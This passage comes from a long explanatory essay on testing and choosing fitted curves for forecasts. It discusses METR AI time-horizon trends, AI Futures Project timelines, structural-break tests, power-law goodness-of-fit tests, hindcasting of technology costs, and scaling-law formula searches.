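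This answers the objection, but it also means the curve should describe the past. The 10% curve, extended back from 16 hours in March 2026, reaches GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds in about 2013, more than five years before GPT-2's release. A constant four-month doubling time reaches it in 2021, two years after the release. If each doubling is about 4.5% shorter than the last, the curve matches both GPT-2's horizon at release and the March 2026 horizon, and it reaches infinity after 89 months, compared with 40 for the 10% curve.

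The forecasters give less weight to systems before GPT-3.5 because METR measured them on very short tasks that seem different in kind from the later ones. This is reasonable, but it leaves less data for estimating the acceleration.

### The case for acceleration

The AI Futures Project relies mainly on two theoretical arguments. One comes from the definition of the time horizon. An AI system that succeeded often enough on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of computing, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues made the same argument and added that an infinite horizon would not mean unlimited ability.

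titotal was unconvinced, since a literally infinite horizon would mean a task that takes a person for ever. The forecasters reply that they only mean a success rate that never drops below the threshold, however long the task. Even on that reading, the argument does not show when the acceleration begins. The forecasters accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though they think this unlikely.

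They also argue that long projects depend heavily on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one project to another, while very short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year projects should therefore require less progress than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. titotal expected the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples and have far more examples of short tasks.

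Neither side has measured this. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated the relative difficulty of different doublings by intuition, then worked out what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of a rise from one to four hours with a rise from one to four weeks implied d = 0.93, and his comparison of weeks with years implied d = 0.7. He settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly. In the 16-hour example, the curve reaches infinity after 50 months if d is 0.92 and after 13 months if d is 0.7.

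Soon after GPT-5's release, another forecaster claimed to find the acceleration in the data. He reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's horizons much better than an exponential, with total squared errors of 0.21 and 1.29. But he had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both on the horizons. The table of errors that favoured the S-curve had the same flaw. When a reader fitted the exponential to the horizons too, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. The forecaster accepted the correction.

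### How much the choice moves the date

The group's later model relates the horizon to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, instead of extending the horizon directly over time. It forecasts effective compute from spending, staff and AI's own contribution to research. Growth in the horizon can therefore slow if spending slows, or speed up if AI makes research faster, whatever the value of d.

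The choice of curve can move a forecast by years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, tried an exponential instead of his preferred accelerating curve. This moved his forecast for an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, five years later, to 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months, an exponential gave 2030.

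In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this approach. The forecasters do not know what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether it would be finite, and people disagree strongly about the acceleration. The forecasters now also use AI companies' revenue and their favourite measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

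A simple version of the uplift model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 now, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. An error in the target matters less than it would for time horizons. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. But the current uplift is uncertain. If it were only 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, the same calculation would give 44 months.

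The methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. They say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### Choosing where the trend begins

A forecaster who rejects smooth acceleration can instead assume that the growth rate changed once. METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times, depending on how much past data the fit includes. The last two columns project growth from 16 hours at each doubling time.

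| Data since | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Time to 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | 7.5 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 5.0 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 3.4 years |

The Chow test is the usual way to check for a break. The analyst fits one line to the logarithms of all the horizons, then fits separate lines before and after a chosen date. The test statistic measures how much the separate lines reduce the squared error, relative to the remaining noise. The test assumes that the analyst knows the date of the break (Hansen 2012, *Structural Breaks*).

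An analyst who picks the date where the bend in the chart looks sharpest violates this assumption. At any one date, noise alone will produce a significant result 5% of the time. An analyst who tries ten dates and reports the best result would have a 40% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if the tests were independent. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

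Standard theory does not give the right threshold when the break date is unknown, because the date is undefined if there was no break. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) provides an alternative. The analyst computes the statistic at every eligible date, takes the largest, and compares it with the distribution of the largest statistic when there is no break. For a change in one coefficient, with the first and last 15% of the sample excluded as break dates, the 5% threshold rises from the standard 3.84 to almost 9.

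Those thresholds still do not suit METR's chart, because they assume a large sample and explanatory variables that behave the same way throughout it, whereas calendar time only increases. An analyst with 15 frontier models can find a suitable threshold by simulating thousands of series from one unbroken line with realistic noise. Searching each series for its best break date shows how often noise alone produces a break as large as the one in the actual data.

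A significant result would also not show that growth changed suddenly, because the test can reject a constant trend when growth changes gradually. On the 4.5% curve described above, the doubling time falls from about eight months at GPT-2's level to four months at 16 hours, with no break. An analyst who fitted two lines to that curve could easily mistake it for a change of regime, and would then forecast a constant doubling time even though growth keeps accelerating.

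Even if a break is real, choosing its date from the data makes the new growth rate look more certain than it is, because the ordinary confidence interval treats the date as known. To keep a test of the new rate valid whatever the size of the break, an analyst may have to raise the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors to about 4.9.

### Did growth speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI, a research institute, also reports a break in trend. The highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

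Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more carefully by comparing how well eight curves predict later data. The curves are a straight line, a line with a possible break, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and five curves that accelerate smoothly, one of them a hyperbola. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest data, predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning test.

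On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, though the data covered only about a year before reasoning models.

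This is good evidence against a constant rate since 2023 for the first three measures. It is weaker evidence that a break came with reasoning models in particular, because the researchers already knew how well those models had done when they chose the curves. All three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

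How long a forecaster should expect a speed-up to last depends partly on its cause. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned against treating the speed-up as the start of growth towards infinity, partly because it also appeared on benchmarks that nobody expects to accelerate that way. He thought it more likely that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They could not keep expanding it at that pace once it took up most of their training compute, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for an automated coder nevertheless moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Time horizons have shown no clear slowdown since, but he had allowed a year or two for one to appear.

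### One pattern on two axes

METR's chart, plotted in hours, curves steeply upwards, while a chart of the ECI since 2024 appears to climb steadily. Gregory Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same pattern on different axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

The ECI comes from a formula much like the one used to reanalyse METR's tasks:

benchmark score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

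Here C is the AI model's capability, and D and α are the difficulty and sharpness of a whole benchmark instead of a single task. With α = 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50% is level with it, and one that scores 88% is two units above it. The formula therefore treats the step from 50% to 88% as twice as large as the one from 27% to 50%. Lewis objects that this ratio comes from the assumed S-curve. Other curves could fit the scores just as well and give steps of different sizes, so the scores show which model is better but not by how much.

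His argument about time horizons starts from METR's raw results, in which each additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. A steady rise in the share of tasks solved therefore appears as exponential growth in hours. Similarly, if the ECI rises by 15 points a year and the horizon doubles every four months, each doubling corresponds to five ECI points.

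Lewis suggests that the exponential arises because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder relative to that person's ability. A child might take a hundred times as long as an adult to solve a multiplication problem, even though the adult is not a hundred times as good at mathematics. If so, steady progress in an AI system's ability would appear as exponential growth when measured in human hours.

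He adds that treating hours as capability leads to odd conclusions. Measured in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all previous progress in AI. On a log scale, it was 1.3 of the more than 14 doublings since GPT-2.

Lewis also doubts that the ECI and METR's horizons independently confirm a speed-up in 2024. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong and weak models more sharply, steady progress will seem to accelerate when models reach them. Similarly, benchmarks released since 2024 have an average α about 1.5 times that of earlier ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that new models were trained for. He calls this evidence far from conclusive. Reasoning models and reasoning benchmarks arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to tell from these data whether progress sped up or the tests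 changed.

The main reply is that hours have a practical meaning that index points lack. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, argues that human time is the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. A manager knows what a week of an engineer's work is worth, but not what five ECI points are worth. Lewis accepts part of this, since employers pay for labour by the hour. But while horizons grew from about one hour to five, the effect of AI on software engineers in METR's studies changed only from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats. Task length also depends on who does the task. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside professionals on tasks taken from METR's code.

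Changing the axis changes the forecast date only if the forecaster assumes that whichever measure is on the axis will follow a simple curve. The AI Futures Project, for example, expects the ECI to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, while the horizon accelerates towards infinity. On that view, a system could reach an infinite horizon at an ordinary ECI score by surpassing people at every task length.

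A small change of scale can shift a forecast of coding uplift by a year. In Kokotajlo's example, uplift minus 1 is now 1 and doubles every five months, so uplift itself is 2 and is currently growing at a rate that would double it in ten months. Uplift reaches 20 in 21 months if uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, but in 33 months if uplift itself grows exponentially from the same level and at the same current rate. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help.

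## Testing whether every curve on the list is wrong

A forecaster can choose the best curve on a list and still not know whether any curve on it is good enough. AIC and BIC don't measure this, because they only compare the curves with each other. The forecaster has to compare each curve's errors with the noise in the measurements, or check its predictions of observations left out of the fit.

### Patterns in the residuals

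If a curve has the right shape, its residuals come from noise and their signs follow no pattern. If the shape is wrong, several residuals in a row tend to have the same sign. The table uses the earlier example, where the true loss is 1 + x^(−0.5) and the analyst fits a power law without a floor, but now with seven noise-free runs.

| x | Measured loss | Fitted power law | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
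| 1 | 2.000 | 1.863 | +7.4% |
| 2.15 | 1.681 | 1.689 | −0.5% |
| 4.64 | 1.464 | 1.531 | −4.4% |
| 10 | 1.316 | 1.388 | −5.2% |
| 21.5 | 1.215 | 1.259 | −3.4% |
| 46.4 | 1.147 | 1.141 | +0.5% |
| 100 | 1.100 | 1.034 | +6.3% |

The residuals are positive, then negative, then positive again, although R-squared on the log axis is 0.95. The data bend away from the fitted straight line, which suggests adding a curve family that levels off.

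With seven points, the signs of the residuals alone are weak evidence. Three positive and four negative residuals in random order would form three or fewer stretches of the same sign one time in five. The size of the residuals is more informative if the analyst knows the noise level, for example from repeating the same training run with different random seeds. The analyst divides each residual by the typical noise, squares the results and adds them up. For a correct curve, this total would average 5 here (seven points minus two fitted parameters). The residuals in the table give a total of 149 if the noise is 1%, which rules out the curve, but only 6 if the noise is 5%.

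An analyst who estimates the noise from the residuals themselves cannot use this test, because any misfit then counts as noise.

### Fit, simulate, refit

Researchers who study how often events of different sizes occur, such as earthquakes or wars, have often claimed a power law because a histogram looked straight on log-log axes. Tsai, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Power-law Ansatz in Complex Systems*, show how easily this can mislead. They crumpled paper and aluminium foil separately and recorded the crackling. The sounds followed power laws with different exponents, 1.68 for paper and 1.22 for foil, but the plot of the pooled data still looked straight. The exponent of a single power law fitted to the pooled data had a standard error of 0.013, smaller than the 0.020 for either material alone.

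Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a test that can reject the power law itself:

1. Fit a power law to the data. Measure the gap between the two, defined as the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fit.
2. Simulate many data sets of the same size from the fitted power law.
3. Fit a new power law to each simulated data set, and measure the gap between that data set and its own fit.
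4. Calculate p, the share of simulated data sets with a larger gap than the real data.

If p is 0.1 or less, they reject the power law. Estimating p to within about 0.01 takes about 2,500 simulated data sets. Step 3 refits the curve to each simulated data set because the analyst has already fitted the curve to the real data, which shrinks the gap between them. Without refitting, the simulated gaps would be too large, and the test would reject too few wrong curves.

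Most power laws describe only values above some minimum, so they estimated the minimum too. In each simulation, they drew the values above it from the fitted power law and the values below it from the real data.

They applied the test to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. It rejected a power law for seven: earthquake intensities, forest fires, the wealth of the richest Americans, web file sizes, links to websites, visits to websites, and the connections in a bacterium's metabolism. Of the 17 that passed, they considered only one truly convincing, the word frequencies in *Moby Dick*. For most of the others, they could not rule out a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve.

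Clauset and colleagues' results for wealth and web files show why ranking the candidate curves is not enough. None of the four alternatives they tried fitted either data set significantly better than the power law, so an analyst who only ranked the candidates could have reported a power law. Clauset and colleagues concluded that none of the five curves described these data well.

### Too little data, or too much

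With about 100 values or fewer, the test usually cannot reject a power law even when the data come from a log-normal or an exponential distribution. Values below the estimated minimum do not count toward this total. The test did not reject a power law for the sizes of 103 religious groups, but only 39 of them were above the minimum, so the result is weak evidence for a power law.

Analysts can use the same four steps for a trend or scaling law by adding simulated noise to the fitted curve and comparing sums of squared residuals. With the seven runs above and a known noise level, the test would reject the power law without a floor almost every time with 1% noise, 56% of the time with 5% noise, and 21% of the time with 10% noise. It would reject a correct curve 10% of the time. METR fitted its trend to little more than a dozen frontier models with wide error bars, so many wrong curves would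 pass the test.

The test can also reject a curve too easily, because it assumes that observations are independent. Earthquakes, for example, come in clusters. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes an analysis that found earthquakes were correlated over more than two years. After the researchers reduced the sample to allow for this, they could no longer reject the power law. But a smaller sample also makes a wrong curve harder to reject, so this result removes the evidence against the power law without showing that it is correct. *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (2019) applied the same correction to network data and still rejected a power law for the number of connections per node.

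A large sample can also reveal deviations too small to matter. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2018) tested nearly 1,000 networks for power laws in the number of connections per node. Only 4% met its strictest standard, and 52% met its weakest. In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (2018), Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues objected that real data never follow a pure power law. Their definition allows deviations that leave the exponent for the largest values unchanged, and by that definition scale-free networks are not rare.

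A forecaster needs to know whether the gap between the curve and the data grows towards the scale being forecast, as it does when the curve leaves out a floor. Checking the curve against held-out data tests this more directly than a p-value does.

### Holding out the largest scales

In random cross-validation, the analyst hides some observations, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the hidden ones, and repeats with different ones hidden. This mainly tests interpolation, so a forecaster should instead hide the observations at the largest scales or the latest dates.

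The next table uses the same seven runs and the power law without a floor.

| Test or forecast | Error |
|---|---|
| Hide each run in turn and predict it | 6% (median) |
| Fit the runs up to x = 10, predict x = 100 | 23% |
| Fit all seven runs, predict x = 1,000 | 25% |
| Fit all seven runs, predict x = 1,000,000 | 68% |

Predicting x = 100 from the runs up to x = 10 is a tenfold extrapolation, and its error is close to that of the real tenfold forecast, from x = 100 to x = 1,000. Hiding one run at a time and predicting it from the others gives a much lower error estimate. Neither test indicates the 68% error at x = 1,000,000, which is 10,000 times the largest measured scale.

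The test should extrapolate as far as the forecast does, measured as a ratio of scales for a scaling law and in years for a trend. The fit may suffer, because it has to leave out the most relevant data. Such a test is also sometimes impossible, since a developer whose runs span a factor of 100 cannot test a forecast that goes 1,000 times beyond them.

The forecaster also needs a standard for judging held-out errors before rejecting the whole list. One standard is the largest error acceptable for the decision. Another is the error of a persistence forecast, which assumes that the latest value will not change. If the best curve's error is no smaller than that, the forecaster has no evidence that fitting a curve helped.

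### Moving the forecast date through history

For a trend over time, an analyst can make many held-out forecasts from one series, a method known as hindcasting:

1. Choose how far ahead to forecast, say three years, and the earliest date with enough data to fit the curves.
2. Fit every curve using only the data available at that date.
3. Forecast the value three years later with each curve and with persistence, and record the errors.
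4. Move the date forward by one year and repeat until the data run out.
5. Compare the sizes of the errors, and check whether they mostly have the same sign.

Counting overlapping forecasts as independent can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A forecast from 2020 to 2023 and one from 2021 to 2024 both cover 2021 to 2023, so a surprise in 2022 affects both. If each year's surprise is independent and the surprises add up, the two errors have a correlation of two thirds. Under the same assumptions, ten five-year forecasts made in successive years give about as much information on the average error as 2.4 independent ones.

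METR's series starts in 2019. If the first fit needs two years of data, an analyst can test a three-year forecast from 2021 to 2024, but the next non-overlapping forecast ends in 2027. Using the test to choose among many curves also adds selection-induced bias.

### Simple formulas for technology costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues applied this method to the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They compared six formulas.

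| Formula | What cost depends on | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production, as a power law | Best by a small margin |
| Lagged Wright | The same, with a one-year delay | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time, as an exponential | Slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Annual production, as a power law | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse far ahead |
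| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of their main comparison. They also blame overfitting for the long-range errors of the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula, which has one more parameter than Wright's. The other formulas had similar errors, and errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

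Wright's and Moore's formulas forecast almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to production^(−m/g), which is Wright's power law. The two formulas would give different forecasts only if production stopped growing at a steady rate. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

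Simple curves can thus give useful forecasts, though the expected errors are large. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, tested the size of forecast errors. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus random shocks that accumulate, and calculated how large the errors should be for forecasts at each distance into the future. The errors in hindcasts for 53 technologies matched these calculations well. A forecaster can use such a result to check whether a curve's errors are larger than its own model allows, even if no other curve does better.

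Both results may be too favourable for a technology whose future is unknown. Nagy and colleagues used every data set they could find with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, and annual production rarely fell much in any of them. Technologies that companies abandoned early are probably underrepresented.

### Solar power and the air speed record

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a yearly *World Energy Outlook* with scenarios for each energy source. Past editions can be used to test forecasts made at successive dates. Auke Hoekstra, an engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared 13 of them with what happened. He found that every edition since 2002 had assumed that solar installation would hardly grow or even shrink, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017).

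The IEA's 2010 outlook implied about 85 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2017, but the actual figure was about 400, the broadcaster DW reports. It projected less than 10 gigawatts of new capacity a year, while installers added almost 99 in 2017. The IEA's main scenario in 2018 still showed annual additions falling steadily to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

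Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each new outlook started from the latest, higher level of annual installations and then held it roughly constant. He objects that this contradicts the known trend in costs, which had fallen by 20% to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. Adding 100 gigawatts a year for 20 years to an initial 400 would multiply total capacity by six. If costs kept falling at that rate per doubling, they would drop by about half, which should increase demand.

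pv magazine's *IEA World Energy Outlook* (2018) notes that the IEA says its scenarios explore possible futures and are not forecasts. The main scenario assumed roughly constant policies, so stronger policies could explain part of the gap. But Koomey asks why installations should stop growing as soon as a scenario begins, when they had grown for a decade under existing policies. pv magazine also reports on a study of all editions of the outlook from 1993 to 2022, which found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate while those for solar were far too low.

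Hoekstra's 13 comparisons overlap, so they are not 13 independent failures. But the errors kept the same sign for well over a decade, which is the kind of pattern step 5 is meant to detect.

The air speed record did level off. On 28 July 1976, Eldon Joersz flew a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird at 3,529.56 km/h, averaged over two passes of a 25-kilometre course. *40 Years Ago Today* (2016), a press release from the World Air Sports Federation (FAI), reports that the record still stood forty years later. The federation's record file, *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, now lists the record as retired because the rules changed, so the press release is better evidence of how long it lasted.

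Persistence would have been right about this record for 40 years, although a similar assumption about annual solar installations failed repeatedly. Hindcasting in 1976 would not have revealed the plateau, because every test would have covered years when the record was still rising. These two cases show that forecasters can err in either direction, but the 62 technologies are a better guide to how simple curves usually perform.

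### A study that published its rival formulas

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) gives readers much of what they need to test a fitted formula. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations to detect problems such as harmful requests. Wu and Wei measure its error on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. In their formula, the lowest error a probe can reach falls as a power law in the size of the language model. As the number D of labelled training examples grows, the error falls from 0.5 towards that floor.

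They tried six functions for how much of that fall a probe has completed, and published each function's typical error. D₀ and g are fitted constants.

| Function | Constants per model | Median error over ten settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hill, D/(D + D₀) | 1 | 0.018 |
| Exponential, 1 − e^(−D/D₀) | 1 | 0.030 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, tanh(D/D₀) | 1 | 0.034 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 0.068 |
| Hill with a free exponent g | 2 | 0.010 |
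| Weibull, 1 − e^(−(D/D₀)^g) | 2 | 0.017 |

These are errors on the fitted data, so they do not show which function forecasts best. Wu and Wei kept the plain Hill function for their main type of probe because it has one fewer constant, although the version with a free exponent fitted more closely. The table shows how much accuracy they gave up.

Wu and Wei tested forecasts by fitting the formula to the smaller models in a family and recording its prediction for the next size before measuring that model's error. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of 72 cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest fitted models. They also compared the formula with persistence, which predicts no change. The formula was within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, and persistence in 49%. Because many predictions shared models and data, they calculated the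 uncertainty by resampling 36 groups of predictions. The 95% interval for the formula's advantage over persistence was 8 to 39 percentage points.

A longer test showed a clearer difference between the formula and persistence. The formula was fitted to models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, then used to predict four larger models in 11 settings.

| Size of predicted model | Formula within 0.02 | Persistence within 0.02 |
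|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64% | 64% |
| 14 billion | 73% | 27% |
| 32 billion | 64% | 27% |
| 72 billion | 73% | 18% |

For probes trained on the most labels, persistence did as well as the formula at 7 billion parameters, so a test that stopped at that size would have shown no benefit from fitting a curve. Across all numbers of labels, only 39% of the formula's predictions for the two largest models were accurate to within 0.02, but for persistence the figure was just 9%.

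Wu and Wei also tested whether their formula led to better decisions. In 45 cases, they used it to predict whether adding labels or using a larger model would be the cheaper way to reach a target error. The predictions were correct in 33 cases. Versions of Chinchilla's and Kaplan's formulas were correct in only 17 and 20. Switching to a larger model once extra labels stopped helping much, without fitting any curve, was correct in 26. If the list had contained only the two older formulas, this comparison would have been a reason to reject both.

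A strict noise test would reject Wu and Wei's formula too. On the task of detecting harmful requests, repeated runs with different seeds typically differed by only 0.0003, while the formula's typical error was 0.040. Freeing the exponent reduced the error to 0.012, still about 40 times the noise. A safety team that can tolerate errors of 0.02 might accept the free-exponent version for this task, but the original formula's error would be too large.

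## Searching more formulas without overfitting

When every curve on a list fails, an analyst has to look for others. Each added formula increases the chance that one will score well by luck, so the best score becomes less trustworthy as the search widens.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose K formulas predict equally well, and their scores on held-out data differ only because of independent, normally distributed noise. The best score then overstates the winner's accuracy by the largest of the K noise values. The table below gives the average overstatement, called selection-induced bias, in standard errors (the typical noise in one score). The last column assumes instead that one formula is better than all the others by two standard errors.

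| Formulas compared (K) | Bias of the best score | √(2 ln K) | Chance that the better formula ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 82% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 12% |

The usual approximation, √(2 ln K), is about 60% too high for four formulas and 15% too high for 1,000. The bias grows slowly, but the chance of finding the better formula falls a lot. More test data would help because it shrinks the standard errors. Keeping the bias of 1,000 formulas as small as that of four would take about ten times as many independent held-out points.

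In practice the bias is usually smaller, because analysts test all the formulas on the same points and one odd measurement affects every score. If each pair of scores has correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, comparing 1,000 formulas produces a bias of 1.0 standard error, the same as comparing four independent ones. Near-copies of a formula therefore add little bias, but they also add little variety to the list.

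McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, correct for this with little computation by using the scores the analyst already has. From the differences between these scores, they estimate how far ahead the best of K equally good models would be by luck, and they correct the winner's score when its lead is not clearly larger. Older methods require more computation. Nested cross-validation runs a second cross-validation inside each round of the first, so the computation grows with the square of the number of rounds. Another method resamples the results many times.

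In a simplified example, if 20 formulas have scores with a typical spread of 3 units, luck alone would put the best about 5.6 units above the average. A winner 5 units above average has therefore shown no real advantage, while one 15 units above is probably better than the others and needs little correction.

McLatchie and Vehtari advise extra care when two models' total log scores differ by less than about 4, because the usual standard error can then be too small. They also warn that the bias builds up when an analyst adds terms one at a time, picking the best at each step. Their method includes a check of its assumptions, and if the check fails, analysts should return to the methods that need more computation. The paper focuses on leaving out one observation at a time, which mostly tests interpolation, but the correction can also be used when the test data come from later dates.

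### Adding one parameter to a standard formula

A cautious way to widen a list is to add a parameter to a family already on it, so that the old formula remains a special case. Broken power laws do this, since without breaks they reduce to a power law with a floor. *Skaling* does it for Chinchilla's formula:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

Setting k to 1 gives Chinchilla's formula, in which a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. The Meta researchers chose this parameter because extra data helped large models more in a public set of 404 training runs. The new formula can reproduce this if k is below 1. Like Chinchilla's, it always predicts a lower loss for a larger model or more data.

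The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the public runs and on a second set that the researchers trained. For the three largest runs in their own set, the average error fell from 5.17% to 0.70%. For the seven largest in the public set, it fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%, although the gains were clear on runs closer to the fitted ones. On the original Chinchilla data and on runs with computer code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the two formulas were about equally accurate. So with enough data, a nested family stays close to the standard one when the extra parameter isn't needed.

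The parameter also made the floor harder to interpret. On the public runs, the fitted floor E fell from 0.45 to 0.03, but the researchers do not conclude that loss can fall almost to zero. None of their runs were large enough for the loss to level off, so a lower k with a higher E could explain the same slowdown.

### Trying a dictionary of transformations

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, had produced the public runs while looking for a better formula, which they named Farseer. They trained about 1,000 models and built the formula in stages:

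1. For each model size N, they measured how much the loss fell when the amount of data D grew by a factor of √2. Taking this difference removes every part of the loss that depends on N alone. The differences were nearly straight on log-log axes, so they chose a power law, B/D^A, and let both A and B vary with model size.
2. They transformed A, B and N with functions from a small dictionary (no change, a logarithm or a power), fitted straight lines, and kept the combination with the smallest residuals.
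3. They subtracted the fitted power law from the loss and repeated the search for the part that depends only on model size.

The result has nine parameters:

L = e^(a₃N^γ + b₃) + e^(a₂N^β + b₂)·D^(−e^(a₁N^α + b₁)).

The dictionary's small size is the main protection against overfitting. With three kinds of transformation, there are only nine ways to pair one for N with one for A, and the same number for B. But choosing between them by the smallest total residual may reflect the units instead of the fit, because residuals in log B are in different units from residuals in B. Comparisons of curves for time horizons have gone wrong in a similar way.

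The held-out runs are therefore better evidence. On six runs outside the fitted grid, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for Chinchilla's formula. One of those runs trained a model with 25.1 billion parameters, several times larger than any in the fit, and Farseer's error on it was 0.47%.

The Meta researchers could not reproduce this accuracy, though they tried several optimizers, including Farseer's own fitting procedure. On their seven large runs from the same project, Farseer's average error was 2.43%, almost the same as Chinchilla's. The two test sets differ somewhat, but Chinchilla's errors on them are similar, so the most likely explanation is that Farseer's nine parameters are hard to fit. Farseer clearly beat Chinchilla in another test, where they predicted high-compute runs from low-compute ones with similar ratios of data to model size.

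### Building formulas from operations

Symbolic regression searches over the formula itself as well as its parameters. A program stores each formula as a tree whose nodes are operations, inputs and parameters. The power law A/x^α, for example, has five nodes: a division, A, a power, x and α.

Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes the most common method, a genetic algorithm. The program starts with random formulas and discards those that fit badly. It makes new ones by changing part of a formula or swapping parts between two formulas, then repeats these steps until it finds a good enough fit or runs out of time.

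To limit overfitting, these programs usually report the most accurate formula at each level of complexity, and the analyst decides how much added accuracy justifies an extra node. Desmond objects that the usual ways of deciding have no rigorous basis and can radically change the result.

A random search can also miss a good formula. Desmond reports a test of five leading programs on 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve. Only one program found the curve, and in a needlessly long form. The test shows that such failures happen but not how often, because it used a single data set and Desmond helped to develop a rival method.

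The rival method, *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022), generates every formula that a chosen set of operations allows, up to a maximum number of nodes. It merges duplicates such as θx and x/θ, fits the parameters of each remaining formula, and ranks them all. The limit is typically ten nodes, which takes about 200 hours of processor time. The work grows so fast with each added node that even much larger computers would raise the limit by only about one node.

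Ten nodes are enough for most standard curves of one input. A power law with a floor needs seven, as does the logistic curve when written as θ₀/(θ₁ + θ₂^x). But Chinchilla's formula, the most common one for training loss, has 13, and a broken power law with one break has about 15. An exhaustive search limited to ten nodes would exclude both, so it still restricts the candidate set. An analyst could get around this by searching for each part of the formula separately, as Li and colleagues did.

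### Charging for every symbol

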